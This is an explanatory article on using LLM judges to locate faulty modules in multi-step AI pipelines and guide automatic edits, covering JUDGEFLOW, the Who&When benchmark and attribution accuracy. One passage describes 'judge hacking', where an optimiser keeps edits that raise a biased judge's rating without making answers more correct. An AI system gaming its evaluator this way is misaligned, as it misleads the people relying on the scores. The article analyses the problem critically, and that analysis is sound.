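# LLM judges that locate faults in a pipeline of modules and guide its revision

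## Pipelines, execution logs and the problem of finding the faulty part

Developers increasingly build AI systems from several modules instead of a single large language model (LLM). One module might search a set of documents, another might write an answer, and another might run code or decide what happens next. Modules that pass work to one another form a pipeline. When a pipeline produces a bad result, someone has to find the module that caused it and change it. Engineers still do this largely by hand, reading logs, adjusting a setting and trying again. A growing body of research uses another LLM, called a judge, to read the log of the failed run, identify the faulty module and pass its diagnosis to a program that makes the edit.

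Such systems go by several names, including compound AI systems, language model programs and agentic workflows. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes them all as graphs. Each node is an operation, such as an LLM call, a document search or a tool call, and the links determine where each node's output goes. The links can depend on the question and on what has happened so far, so two questions may take different routes through the same pipeline.

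### Three modules and one score

A system that answers employees' questions from a company's documents might have three modules. The retriever finds the passages that look most relevant. The reader, an LLM, writes an answer from those passages. The checker, another LLM call, compares the answer with the passages and either releases it or holds it back. A run in which the checker holds back a bad answer still counts as a failure, because the employee doesn't get a good one. If each module does its job correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, and a run succeeds only when all three do, the system succeeds in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of runs.

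The overall score of 72.9% is not enough to tell which module to fix. A system with a retriever that is right 72.9% of the time, a perfect reader and a perfect checker would get the same score. Making the reader perfect would raise the original system's score to 81%, but it would not help the second system, whose reader is already perfect. Failures in the original system also start in all three modules. The retriever is the first to go wrong in 10% of runs, the reader in 9% and the checker in 8.1%, or roughly 37%, 33% and 30% of the failures.

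Real modules fail at different rates, and a later one sometimes corrects an earlier mistake. In *From Logs to Faults*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026) examined 1,500 runs of five open-source pipelines for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means answering questions from retrieved documents. At least one stage was faulty in 37% of the runs, and more than a third of those runs still ended in a correct answer. Of the 357 runs with wrong answers, 71% had a fault before the generator, which corresponds to the reader here and writes the text the user sees. Modules that check evidence can also cause many errors. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) analysed 200 errors and traced 32.5% to retrieval and 24.5% to the module that assesses the gathered evidence.

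### One failed run, read through its log

An execution log, also called a trace or trajectory, is the record of one run. In *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this record includes the instructions, search queries, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, memory operations, messages between agents and the final response. Many systems store the log as spans. Each span covers one operation and has a start time, an end time, a status and some context. *A²E* (2026) describes how links between parent and child spans preserve which operation led to which. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports that a typical run has tens to a few hundred spans.

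The running example needs only three entries. An employee has asked how many days of parental leave new staff get.

| Module | What it received | What it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | The question | Several passages, including the part of the leave policy that gives the number of days |
| Reader | The question and the passages | A reply that the documents do not contain this information |
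| Checker | The reply and the passages | Approval, so the reply goes to the employee |

Except for the checker, the case comes from Naveed and colleagues. Anyone who saw only the reply would suspect the retriever, because a failed search would also lead to "not in the documents". But the policy is among the passages in the log, so the retriever was not at fault. The reader had the number in its input and did not use it. The checker also failed, since it approved a statement that the passages contradict.

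Failure attribution means naming the module or step responsible for a failed run. Much of the research ties responsibility to the decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In this example, if the checker had blocked the reply, the employee would still have had no answer. The decisive error is the reader's, because the run would have succeeded if the reader had used the passage, provided the checker let the right answer through.

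Naveed and colleagues use a different definition, under which a stage is faulty whenever its output departs from what its input called for. By that definition, the reader and the checker are both at fault. Runs that succeed can also contain faults. In another of their cases, a chatbot correctly explains what GDPR stands for, although the retriever missed the section that defines it and the generator answered from its training data. The run counts as a success when scored on accuracy, but the same retriever will fail on any question about the company's own procedures, which no model learned in training.

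When several mistakes could count as the fault, the usual convention is to label the earliest. The human annotators in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) did this because errors carry through to later steps. They attributed errors to retrieval more often than the paper's automatic classifier did, which tended to attribute them to the generator.

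Logs also have limits as evidence. Raw records of calls to outside services often don't identify the module that made them, so a diagnostic tool must first match each call to its module. More seriously, a log shows the order of events, which is not enough to establish what caused a failure. *When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026) points out that in systems that search several times, an irrelevant document from the first search can lead to a misdirected second query, with the error becoming visible only as a wrong answer after the third search. A later search can also repair the damage. A suspicious entry may therefore be the cause of a failure, a consequence of something earlier, or harmless.

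### What an optimiser can change

The optimiser is the program or LLM that proposes edits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits an AI agent into the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) and a scaffold, also called a harness, of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Most of the methods relevant here leave the weights alone and edit the harness, which is typically faster and easier to undo.

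In the running example, an optimiser might tell the reader to quote the relevant sentence before answering, or make the retriever return ten passages instead of five. It might also add a rule that sends a rejected answer back to the reader for another attempt, which changes the structure of the pipeline as well as the contents of a module. Lee and colleagues classify methods by this difference. Some keep the structure fixed and tune the contents of each node, while others may add, remove or reconnect nodes.

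The module that causes the most failures is not always the best one to edit. In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) studied a four-module customer-service pipeline in which the router, which picks the next tool, contributed most to failures. Adding five worked corrections to the router's prompt made results worse on two of the three models they tried. The same kind of patch worked better in the query rewriter at the start of the pipeline, though on the third model the difference could be due to chance. The diagnosis still seems to have been right, because replacing the router's output with the correct one helped a great deal on the two models where they tried it. They hypothesize that patching the router hurt results because later modules had adapted to its habitual errors.

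### Why nobody can simply trace the score back

Working out how much each part contributed to a result is the credit-assignment problem. In simpler symbols than those of Lee and colleagues, an optimiser looks for the system $S$ with the highest average grade $G$ over $n$ training questions:

$$G(S) = \frac{g(S(x_1), r_1) + \dots + g(S(x_n), r_n)}{n}$$

where $x_1$ is the first question, $S(x_1)$ is the system's final answer to it, $r_1$ is information for grading that answer (a reference answer, for instance) and $g$ is the metric. The modules appear nowhere in the metric. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, name this as one reason the problem is intractable to solve exactly: supervision exists only at the level of the whole task.

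One way around this problem is to grade each module separately. That requires a correct answer for every intermediate step, which developers seldom have, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that component tests can miss bugs in how the parts fit together. Another way is to change one module at a time and measure the overall score. In the running example, raising the checker from 90% to 95% lifts the system from 72.9% to about 77%. On 100 test questions, the score has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so noise could easily hide this gain of about 4 points. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tried one-at-a-time changes in preliminary experiments and found them no more effective than other approaches and considerably slower. They also note that some changes don't affect the score until another module improves.

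Neural networks pose the same problem on a much larger scale, with up to billions of weights to adjust, and backpropagation solves it. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) explains that backpropagation works because the parts of a network are connected by differentiable functions, such as matrix multiplication. These functions have slopes, so we can use calculus to work out how much the final error would rise or fall if any one weight changed slightly. The chain rule lets us calculate these sensitivities layer by layer, working backwards from the output.

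The reader and the checker communicate through a sentence. A word such as "not" is either in the sentence or absent, so we cannot increase it by 0.001 and measure how the error changes. Likewise, the retriever either returns a passage or leaves it out. Many pipelines also use models rented from companies that do not expose the weights, so developers cannot compute even the slopes inside a module. Reinforcement learning can train a pipeline's models without slopes between modules, and Lee and colleagues list several systems that do so, but a reward for the final answer still does not show which module was responsible for it.

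Feedback can pass between modules as language. For example, one LLM can write that the reader module overlooked a figure in the second passage, and another can revise that module's prompt accordingly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues pass such criticism backwards from module to module and metaphorically call it a textual gradient. The other main approach is to have a judge read the whole log at once.

### Two jobs for a judge

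The word "judge" covers two jobs. A diagnosing judge reads the log of a failed run and says which module or step is to blame, and why. *FARSIQA* (2025), which concerns a system for questions about Islam, prints instructions for a diagnosing judge in which the LLM must pick the single primary point of failure from a list that runs from badly split questions, through failed retrieval, to faulty generation. A scoring judge rates an output, and edits are meant to raise that rating. The optimiser uses the diagnosis to decide where to edit and the rating to check whether the edit helped. The checker in the running example is a module of the pipeline, not a judge in either sense, and can itself be at fault.

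A system can use an LLM to assign blame without using one to score results, or the reverse. In *JUDGEFLOW* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an LLM ranks the parts of a workflow by blame, but the score comes from ground-truth reference answers that do not depend on the judge. DEEVO (Ren and colleagues) instead evolves a population of prompts and takes its fitness score from the win rate in debates that LLMs decide. TextGrad's objective can be either a set of unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code works, or an LLM's written evaluation. With the second option, both the goal and the criticism come from an LLM's opinion.

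The distinction matters because the two judges cause different problems when they are wrong. If a diagnosing judge blames the wrong module and the optimiser tests the resulting edit against ground truth, it will probably see no gain and discard the edit, having wasted some time and money. Testing gives only partial protection, because if the judge blames the reader every time, the optimiser will never try to repair a broken retriever.

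Errors in a scoring judge are harder to catch, since the faulty rating is also used to test each edit. Suppose the judge gives higher ratings to long, confident answers. An edit that makes the reader wordier will raise the rating without making more answers correct, and the optimiser will keep it. Over many rounds, the search can come to favour answers that the judge overrates, a problem called judge hacking.

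### From grading answers to blaming parts

Researchers used LLMs to grade whole outputs before using them to find faulty modules. Constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, had a model criticise and rank responses against written principles. By 2023 researchers were using LLMs to rate text in place of expensive human graders, and were reporting biases in the ratings. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) had an LLM criticise a prompt's mistakes and rewrite the prompt to fix them. The method used labelled data to select the best rewrites and improved the starting prompt's performance by up to 31%, on classification tasks that used a single prompt. In 2024 researchers extended prompt optimisation to whole pipelines. TextGrad sent criticism through them, while MIPRO (Opsahl-Ong and colleagues) built a statistical model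 of which combinations of prompts score well. More work on assigning blame appeared in 2025, including studies of automatic failure attribution in groups of cooperating agents and in RAG pipelines. In 2026 JUDGEFLOW connected an optimiser to a judge that assigns blame. Later work that year relies less on the judge's first verdict. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) has other evaluators check the verdict and then retrains the judge on their feedback. *Beyond Prompt or Skill?* (Shou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assigns responsibility by temporarily changing each component in turn and measuring how much the result improves.

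## One complete loop: ranking the blocks by blame and editing the worst

Ma and colleagues released JUDGEFLOW in January 2026 and tested it on maths problems and programming tasks. In each round, the system runs a workflow (their word for a pipeline) on a set of training questions, and an LLM judge ranks the workflow's parts by blame for every failure. An optimiser then makes one change at the part with the worst overall ranking, and the system scores the new version against reference answers.

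### Why the judge ranks blocks

The smallest parts of a workflow are operators, which are ready-made actions. Ma and colleagues use five. One writes a candidate solution, another runs code against test cases, and a third asks the model to improve an existing solution. A fourth writes several solutions and combines them, and the fifth solves maths problems by writing and running Python code, fixing errors as it goes.

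Operators sit inside blocks, which come in three types:

- A sequence block runs its operators one after another.
- A loop block repeats its operators until they meet a stopping condition or reach a maximum number of repeats, three by default.
- A conditional block runs one operator as a check and then follows one of two branches, depending on the result.

The best workflow the search found for MBPP, a set of Python programming tasks, has one block of each type. A sequence block writes a function, a loop block tests it, and a conditional block tests it again and sends it for revision if it fails.

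The judge ranks blocks rather than individual operators because operators don't always run. If the function passes its test in the conditional block, the revision operator never starts, and the log has no record of it to judge. The block as a whole still receives an input and passes on an output in every run. But ranking blocks makes the diagnosis coarser, because when the judge blames the conditional block, the ranking doesn't show whether the test or the revision was at fault.

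The blocks run in a fixed order. If $x$ is the question and $a_{i-1}$ is what the previous block passed on, block $i$ produces

$$a_i = f_i(a_{i-1}, x), \qquad i = 1, \dots, M$$

where $M$ is the number of blocks and $a_0$ is empty. With the metric $g$ and the reference answer $r$ as before, the score is $s = g(a_M, r)$. A run fails if $s$ is below a threshold, which Ma and colleagues set to 1, so anything short of full marks is a failure. The judge never sees the successful runs. It therefore misses any fault that a later block repaired, and Naveed and colleagues found many of those in RAG pipelines.

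### From many rankings to one block

For each failed run, the judge receives the question, the correct answer, the wrong answer, the structure of the workflow, and a log of every block's input and output. The judge is prompted to identify where the first critical deviation entered and whether any later block had enough information to correct it. Earlier blocks bear more responsibility for introducing an error, and later ones for failing to correct it. If two blocks seem equally responsible, the judge should consider, for each one, whether the final answer would have been correct if that block's output had been correct. This applies the test for a decisive error as a thought experiment, without rerunning the workflow to check the judge's conclusion.

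The judge must then rank the blocks from 1 (most responsible) to $M$ (least responsible), using each rank exactly once. The prompt allows it to form a short reason internally but restricts its output to the ranks. The optimiser therefore receives the choice of block to work on and some examples of failures, but no explanation of what went wrong.

If $\rho_{t,i}$ is the rank of block $i$ in failed run $t$, and there are $T$ failed runs, JUDGEFLOW selects the block with the lowest sum:

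$$i^* = \arg\min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_{t,i}$$

Ma and colleagues add up the ranks because they expect single verdicts to be noisy. The calculation is the same as in the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates and the one with the best total wins. Here the failed runs act as the voters and the blocks as the candidates.

The system also keeps a log of failures for each block. It records each failed run in the log of the block that the judge ranked first in that run, along with the question, the correct answer and all the intermediate outputs. After using the sum to select a block, the system gives the optimiser a sample from that block's log only.

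In a workflow with two blocks, summing the ranks picks the same block as counting first places. A block that comes first in $f$ of the $T$ runs comes second in the rest, so its ranks sum to $f + 2(T - f) = 2T - f$, which is lowest for the block with the most first places. The two rules can differ with three blocks, the most that JUDGEFLOW allows.

### Five failed runs

Suppose the retriever, reader and checker from the running example are three sequence blocks, and the pipeline has failed on five training questions. In runs 1 to 3 the retriever missed the right passage. The reader correctly replied that the passages did not contain the answer, and the checker correctly approved the reply. Runs 4 and 5 resemble the parental-leave case, where the reader made the decisive error and the checker missed it. The judge might return these ranks:

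| Failed run | Retriever | Reader | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of ranks | 9 | **8** | 13 |
| First places | **3** | 2 | 0 |

The retriever caused three of the five failures and ranks first most often. But the reader has the lowest sum of ranks, so JUDGEFLOW would edit the reader.

Sometimes that is the better choice, because a block that contributes to every failure may be more worth repairing than one that ruins three runs and works perfectly in the other two. But here the reader did nothing wrong in runs 1 to 3. It came second only because every block must get a rank, and there was no good reason to rank it above the checker. If the judge had put the checker second in two of those three runs, the reader's sum would have been 10 and the checker's 11, and JUDGEFLOW would have selected the retriever,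 which had the lowest sum at 9. The choice of block can therefore depend on how the judge orders blocks that worked correctly.

A forced ranking assigns some blame to every block even when all of them worked. Suppose that in run 5 the reader had found the right passage and given the current figure for parental leave, but the reference answer was out of date. The metric marks the run as a failure, and the judge has no way to answer that no block is at fault. If it puts the reader first again, the sums stay at 9 for the retriever and 8 for the reader. Without that run they would be 6 and 7, so one bad reference answer has changed which block the system edits. It has also put a correct reply into the reader's log as an example of an error, alongside only one genuine mistake. Ambiguous questions can cause the same problems. These are likely to grow as a workflow improves, because edits remove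 the genuine failures but not the faulty questions.

### One edit near the blamed block

The optimiser, another LLM, must choose exactly one of three actions. It can add a new block immediately before or after the selected one, remove the selected block, or modify it, for instance by rewriting an instruction or swapping an operator. In symbols,

$$W' = \text{Optimiser}(W, B_{i^*}, A, \text{sample}(L_{i^*}))$$

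where $W$ is the current workflow, $B_{i^*}$ is the selected block, $A$ is the action, $L_{i^*}$ is that block's log and $W'$ is the new workflow. The optimiser's prompt also contains the current score and the history of earlier attempts, which it must not repeat. It warns against overfitting to the examples and caps the workflow at three blocks.

The pipeline in the example already has three blocks, so the optimiser cannot add one, and removing the reader would leave nothing to write the answers. The optimiser will therefore presumably modify the reader. The reader's log contains runs 4 and 5, so a sensible edit would tell the reader to quote the relevant sentence before answering. If this repairs both runs, only the three failures caused by the retriever will remain. The retriever will then have the lowest sum in the next round, and the optimiser will reach it one round late. If the edit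 repairs neither run, the judge will probably blame the reader again. The ban on repeats would then lead the optimiser to try other edits to the reader while the retriever stays broken.

Blame is also less informative about an added block than about a modified one. Ma and colleagues describe a two-block workflow for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Block 1 generated three solutions and combined them; block 2 used the result to write a program that produced the final answer. The judge blamed block 2 in one failed run and block 1 in another. Across all failures, block 1 ranked worst, and the optimiser inserted a new block between the two to refine the candidate solutions.

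The paper presents this as an example of a targeted improvement, but the case doesn't show that the judge had to name the right block for the optimiser to find this edit. The rules allow additions on either side of the blamed block, so the optimiser could have inserted the same block in the same place if the judge had blamed block 2. The diagnosis may still have helped by determining which failures the optimiser saw.

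### Ground truth decides which workflows survive

The new workflow's average score on the training questions, $G(W')$, determines whether it enters a pool of the best $K$ workflows:

$$\text{Pool} \leftarrow \text{Top-}K\big(\text{Pool} \cup \{(W', G(W'))\}\big)$$

Ma and colleagues use $K = 3$. This rule does not use the judge's ranks, so an edit can enter the pool despite a mistaken diagnosis if it happens to raise the score, or drop out despite a correct one if better workflows fill the three places.

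The next round doesn't always start from the best workflow. The system draws a starting point at random from the pool, with higher scores more likely:

$$\Pr(W_j) = \frac{\exp\big((G_j - G_{\max})/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((G_k - G_{\max})/\tau\big)}$$

where $G_j$ is the score of workflow $j$, $G_{\max}$ is the highest score in the pool and the sum runs over the whole pool. This is a softmax, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly it favours the leader. If the three workflows score 0.84, 0.82 and 0.80, a temperature of 0.02 gives them chances of 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature of 0.1 gives 40%, 33% and 27%. The paper doesn't state the value used. The rule is a variant of one from *AFlow* (2024), an earlier system that searches for workflows without a diagnosing judge and always keeps the initial workflow among the possible starting points.

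JUDGEFLOW uses reference answers to compute the score and also includes them in the judge's prompt. This suits maths problems and code with tests. A company that wanted to use JUDGEFLOW on its employees' questions would first have to write correct answers to many of them.

### Results on maths and code

In the main experiments, Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to run the workflows, judge the failures and make the edits. The search lasted 20 rounds. They tested the resulting workflows on separate questions from four benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH (harder competition problems), and MBPP and HumanEval (programming tasks).

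The strongest competitor was *MermaidFlow* (2025), which represents workflows as diagrams and evolves them by mutation and combining two parents. It also uses an LLM judge, but for a different purpose. In each round it generates four candidate workflows, and the judge picks the most promising one to run on the validation questions. Because both systems use a judge, comparing them doesn't show the effect of having one.

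The scores below are percentages of test questions answered correctly, averaged over three runs. The last column converts JUDGEFLOW's lead over MermaidFlow into a number of questions, using the test-set sizes that *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (2026) lists for these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Plain prompting | AFlow | MermaidFlow | JUDGEFLOW | Lead over MermaidFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
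| GSM8K | 87.8 | 90.1 | 92.4 | 93.0 | about 6 of 1,055 |
| MATH | 48.6 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 58.5 | about 15 of 486 |
| MBPP | 73.9 | 81.7 | 82.3 | 83.8 | about 5 of 341 |
| HumanEval | 87.0 | 90.1 | 92.9 | 93.4 | less than 1 of 131 |
| Average | 74.3 | 78.7 | 80.8 | 82.2 | |

JUDGEFLOW comes first on all four, but only its lead on MATH is large. The table doesn't report the spread across the three runs. The competitors' scores seem to come from earlier papers, because the rows for AFlow and several others match those in *MermaidFlow* after rounding.

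Scores for the same method can vary between papers. *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (2025) also tested AFlow with GPT-4o-mini and got 51.3 on MATH and 91.2 on GSM8K, which differ from the figures above by 1.5 and 1.1 points. Differences of that size are larger than JUDGEFLOW's leads on GSM8K and HumanEval. But AFlow's average over the four benchmarks is almost the same in both papers, because the differences partly cancel, so JUDGEFLOW's average lead of 1.4 points is harder to dismiss than its small leads on single benchmarks.

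The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of method. In its own paper, *AFlow* used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, as the optimiser and kept GPT-4o-mini for execution. It scored 56.2 on MATH, 83.4 on MBPP and 94.7 on HumanEval, close to JUDGEFLOW's results and better on HumanEval. It also scored 93.5 on GSM8K, but the two GSM8K tests must have differed, because plain prompting scored 92.7 in that paper and 87.8 in the table above.

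Ma and colleagues also tried stronger models as both the judge and the optimiser. JUDGEFLOW's score on MBPP rose from 83.8 to 84.5 with GPT-4o and to 84.4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a gain of about two questions in each case. Because they replaced the judge and the optimiser together, it's unclear whether better diagnosis or better editing was responsible.

They also compared JUDGEFLOW with AFlow on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, using GPT-4.1-mini. The search used the 2024 problems for training, and the test used the 2025 problems. Over five runs, JUDGEFLOW averaged 44.67% and AFlow 42.00%. The 2025 set has 30 problems (*Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows*, 2026), so each method made 150 attempts. JUDGEFLOW got 67 right and AFlow 63, and a difference of four is weak evidence that JUDGEFLOW is better.

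The transfer tests ran workflows built for one benchmark on another. A JUDGEFLOW workflow optimised on MATH scored 92.89 on GSM8K, against 91.95 for AFlow's. One optimised on MBPP scored 93.89 on HumanEval, against 90.84 for AFlow's, or 123 correct answers to 119. Neither workflow lost much from the transfer, and the MBPP one even scored slightly higher on HumanEval than the 93.4 of the workflows that JUDGEFLOW had optimised for HumanEval, although the difference is less than one question. This is some evidence that the edits don't just exploit particular training questions, at least between benchmarks as similar as these.

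In one round on GSM8K, evaluation cost $0.45 and judging cost about $0.01, roughly 2% as much. Judging cost less because evaluation runs the whole workflow on every training question, while the judge reads only the failures, which are few on GSM8K. Judging would take a larger share of the cost on MATH, where about four in ten questions still fail, and probably a much larger share in pipelines whose logs contain hundreds of spans.

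### How much of the gain comes from the diagnosis

Unlike AFlow, JUDGEFLOW has a judge, builds workflows from at most three blocks, and uses a different rule for choosing the starting point. On MBPP it improved quickly in the first five rounds, while AFlow made little progress until late in the search. Ma and colleagues treat this comparison as a test of the judge and the blocks together, and it can't separate their effects. Dividing the same operators into three blocks might make a workflow easier for an LLM to edit, whichever block the judge selects.

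The January version of the paper had a more direct test. On MBPP, the score fell from 83.8 to 81.8 without the blocks and to 80.6 without the judge. The drop without the judge is about 11 of 341 questions, and it is the best evidence in either version that the judge contributes something. But the January version doesn't explain how the optimiser chose its edits without the judge, or whether it still saw examples of failures. The February version omits the table.

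Neither version reports how often the judge blames the right block. Measuring this would require failed runs in which people had labelled the faulty block, or in which someone had repaired one block and rerun the rest. The appendices define the operators and blocks and print the prompts, but include no such test.

The experiments also lack a control that edits a randomly chosen block while keeping the blocks, the optimiser, the pool and the examples of failures the same. The cap on the number of blocks makes this omission more serious. A random choice finds the most harmful block a third of the time in a three-block workflow and half the time in a two-block one. Over 20 rounds, with ground truth used to discard failed edits, a random search would edit the most harmful block several times. The judge's advantage over chance should be larger in a pipeline with ten or twenty modules, but its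 task would be harder there too, and these experiments don't include such a pipeline.

The training sets are also small. *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* lists 264 training questions for GSM8K, 119 for MATH, 86 for MBPP and 33 for HumanEval. Ma and colleagues say they divided the data as earlier studies did, so their numbers are probably similar. A HumanEval workflow that gets 93% of its training questions right fails on only two or three, which leaves very few rankings to add up. Each question is also worth three percentage points of the training score, so a single lucky answer can decide which workflow stays in the pool. At JUDGEFLOW's level of accuracy, a MATH workflow fails on around 50 questions per round. JUDGEFLOW also has its largest lead on MATH, as one would expect if the judge's rankings were useful but needed enough failures. But MATH also leaves every method the most room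 for improvement, and MermaidFlow gained nearly seven points over plain prompting there.

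## How a judge reads a log and names the faulty step

Ma and colleagues did not test their judge on failed runs in which people had marked the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a collection of 184 such runs called Who&When, which much of the later work on failure attribution uses as a test. In each run, LLM agents failed to answer a question that required work such as web searches, file reading or calculation. Each agent is a module with its own role and tools, and each of its actions is one step of the log.

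### A mistake defined by its correction

Who&When turns the idea of a decisive error into a formula. Let $\tau$ be the log of a run, and let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent $i$ made a mistake at step $t$. The intervention replaces that action with a correct one, leaves the earlier steps alone, and adjusts the later steps so that they are correct too. If $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the resulting log, the mistake is decisive when

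$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = 1 \iff Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

When a run contains several decisive errors, the label goes to the earliest:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\,:\,\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1} t$$

In the parental-leave run, $\Delta = 1$ for the reader's reply at step 2 and $\Delta = 0$ for the checker's approval at step 3, because only correcting the reader's reply gets the employee an answer.

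The earliest-error rule starts to matter when the pipeline can recover from a mistake. Suppose the checker can send a rejected reply back to the reader for another attempt. Correcting either module's mistake could then save the run, so both mistakes are decisive, and under the rule, the reader's counts as the fault because it came first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, TraceElephant, that defines the decisive step as the earliest one after which failure is inevitable. By that definition the checker is at fault, because failure isn't inevitable while a later module is still supposed to catch the mistake. The correct answer for the same log can therefore differ between benchmarks.

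Taken literally, the Who&When formula can count a harmless mistake as the decisive error, because it also adjusts the later steps. Suppose the retriever had returned the leave policy together with an irrelevant passage. If we remove that passage and also make the reader and the checker act correctly, the run succeeds. The irrelevant passage then counts as the decisive error, although it did no harm.

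The annotators followed a looser rule, which was to pick the agent with the most serious mistake and then a step at which that agent went wrong. Three experts did this by reading the logs and retracing web searches, without making the correction and rerunning the system. It took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels, and the three settled these cases by discussion.

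### Three ways to read the log

In the simplest procedure, the judge receives the question and the whole log in one prompt, then names the agent at fault, the faulty step and the reason for its choice. In the running example, the judge could compare the passages, the false reply and the approval.

In the step-by-step procedure, the judge reads the log through step 1 and decides whether the latest action contains an error that could hinder the solution. If not, it reads the log through step 2, and so on until it finds an error. In the running example, the judge should pass the retriever and stop at the reader, without seeing the checker's approval. A false alarm would end the search too early. For example, if the judge objected to an irrelevant passage at step 1, it would blame the retriever and never reach the reader.

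In binary search, the judge decides which half of the log contains the critical mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains. A log of 64 steps takes six decisions. The judge can't return to a half it has ruled out or see it in later rounds, so it may have to assess a reply without the passages the reply was based on.

The three methods use very different numbers of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If a log has $n$ steps of $T$ tokens each, a single reading takes about $nT$ tokens and binary search about $2nT$. Going step by step can take up to $n(n+1)T/2$, because each prompt repeats everything before it. For 50 steps, the totals are about $50T$ for a single reading, $100T$ for binary search and up to $1{,}275T$ for step by step. On the longer logs in Who&When, Zhang and colleagues measured averages of about 17,000, 35,000 and 88,000 tokens, respectively.

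In a hybrid method, the judge first reads the whole log to name the agent, then goes step by step through only that agent's actions. This raised step accuracy on the long logs from 7.9% to 12.3%, or from four or five correct logs to seven, but used nearly nine times as many tokens as a single reading.

### What GPT-4o scored in 2025

The main tests used GPT-4o. The 126 short logs have at most ten steps and come from teams of agents that a program assembled for each question. The 58 long logs have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator assigns work to specialists. Each pair of figures in the table gives the judge's accuracy first with, then without, the correct answer to the question.

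| Procedure | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 54.3 / 51.1 | 12.5 / 13.5 | 55.2 / 53.4 | 5.3 / 3.5 |
| Step by step | 35.2 / 26.0 | 25.5 / 15.3 | 34.5 / 32.8 | 7.0 / 8.8 |
| Binary search | 44.1 / 30.1 | 24.0 / 16.6 | 51.7 / 36.2 | 6.9 / 6.9 |

The paper's abstract reports that "the best method" reached 53.5% accuracy in naming the faulty agent and 14.2% in naming the faulty step, and later papers often start from these two numbers. The two results come from different procedures. A judge that read the whole log at once scored 53.5% on agents, averaged over the four conditions, but only 8.7% on steps. A judge that went step by step scored 14.2% on steps but 32.1% on agents.

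On the short logs, all three procedures did worse than chance at finding the faulty step when the judge wasn't given the correct answer. A random guess finds it 19% of the time.

Showing the judge the correct answer improved agent accuracy in all six comparisons. The paper reports the same benefit for step accuracy, but its figures show three gains, two losses and a tie. In TraceElephant, the correct answer raised both, with the step accuracy of a single reading rising from 22.7% to 28.1% and agent accuracy from 58.0% to 62.2%. A judge can use the answer to see where a run departed from it. JUDGEFLOW's judge has the correct answer, but a judge that works on live questions from employees usually would not.

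Accuracy also fell as logs grew longer. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, exact-step accuracy was close to zero under all three procedures, though a single reading came within five steps of the label 43% of the time. That may be enough for a developer who will read that part of the log anyway. An optimiser that edits whichever module acted at the named step needs more precision, because neighbouring steps often belong to different modules.

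When Zhang and colleagues stopped asking the judge for a reason, its accuracy at naming the faulty agent in a single reading fell by 7.4 points on the short logs. JUDGEFLOW's judge outputs only ranks, so it may lose some accuracy.

Verdicts this unreliable can still be useful when combined over many logs. The long logs all come from one system, so Zhang and colleagues could count how often each agent was blamed. All three procedures blamed the web-browsing agent most often, and so did the annotators. Two of the three also agreed with the annotators on the two agents blamed most often. JUDGEFLOW relies on the same effect when it adds up ranks over many failures. This evidence comes from only one system, though, and a judge that tended to blame the web-browsing agent whatever the log contained would have matched the annotators just as well.

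### Where accuracy stood in late 2026

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested five recent commercial models on part of Who&When, using plain prompts.

| Model | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs | Right agent, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | 68% |
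| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% | 68% |

The paper doesn't state which reading procedure the commercial models used. They probably read step by step, because the scores for small open models in the same table are identical to those models' step-by-step scores elsewhere in the paper. If so, the fair comparison is with GPT-4o's scores of 15% to 26% on short logs and 7% to 9% on long ones.

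The percentages are all multiples of 1/63 or 1/28, which implies a small test of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, about half of Who&When. On the long logs, the gap between 36% and 39% is a single log. The standard error there is about 9 points, so the scores are too imprecise to rank the models, except perhaps at the extremes. The rise since 2025 is far too large to be explained by noise.

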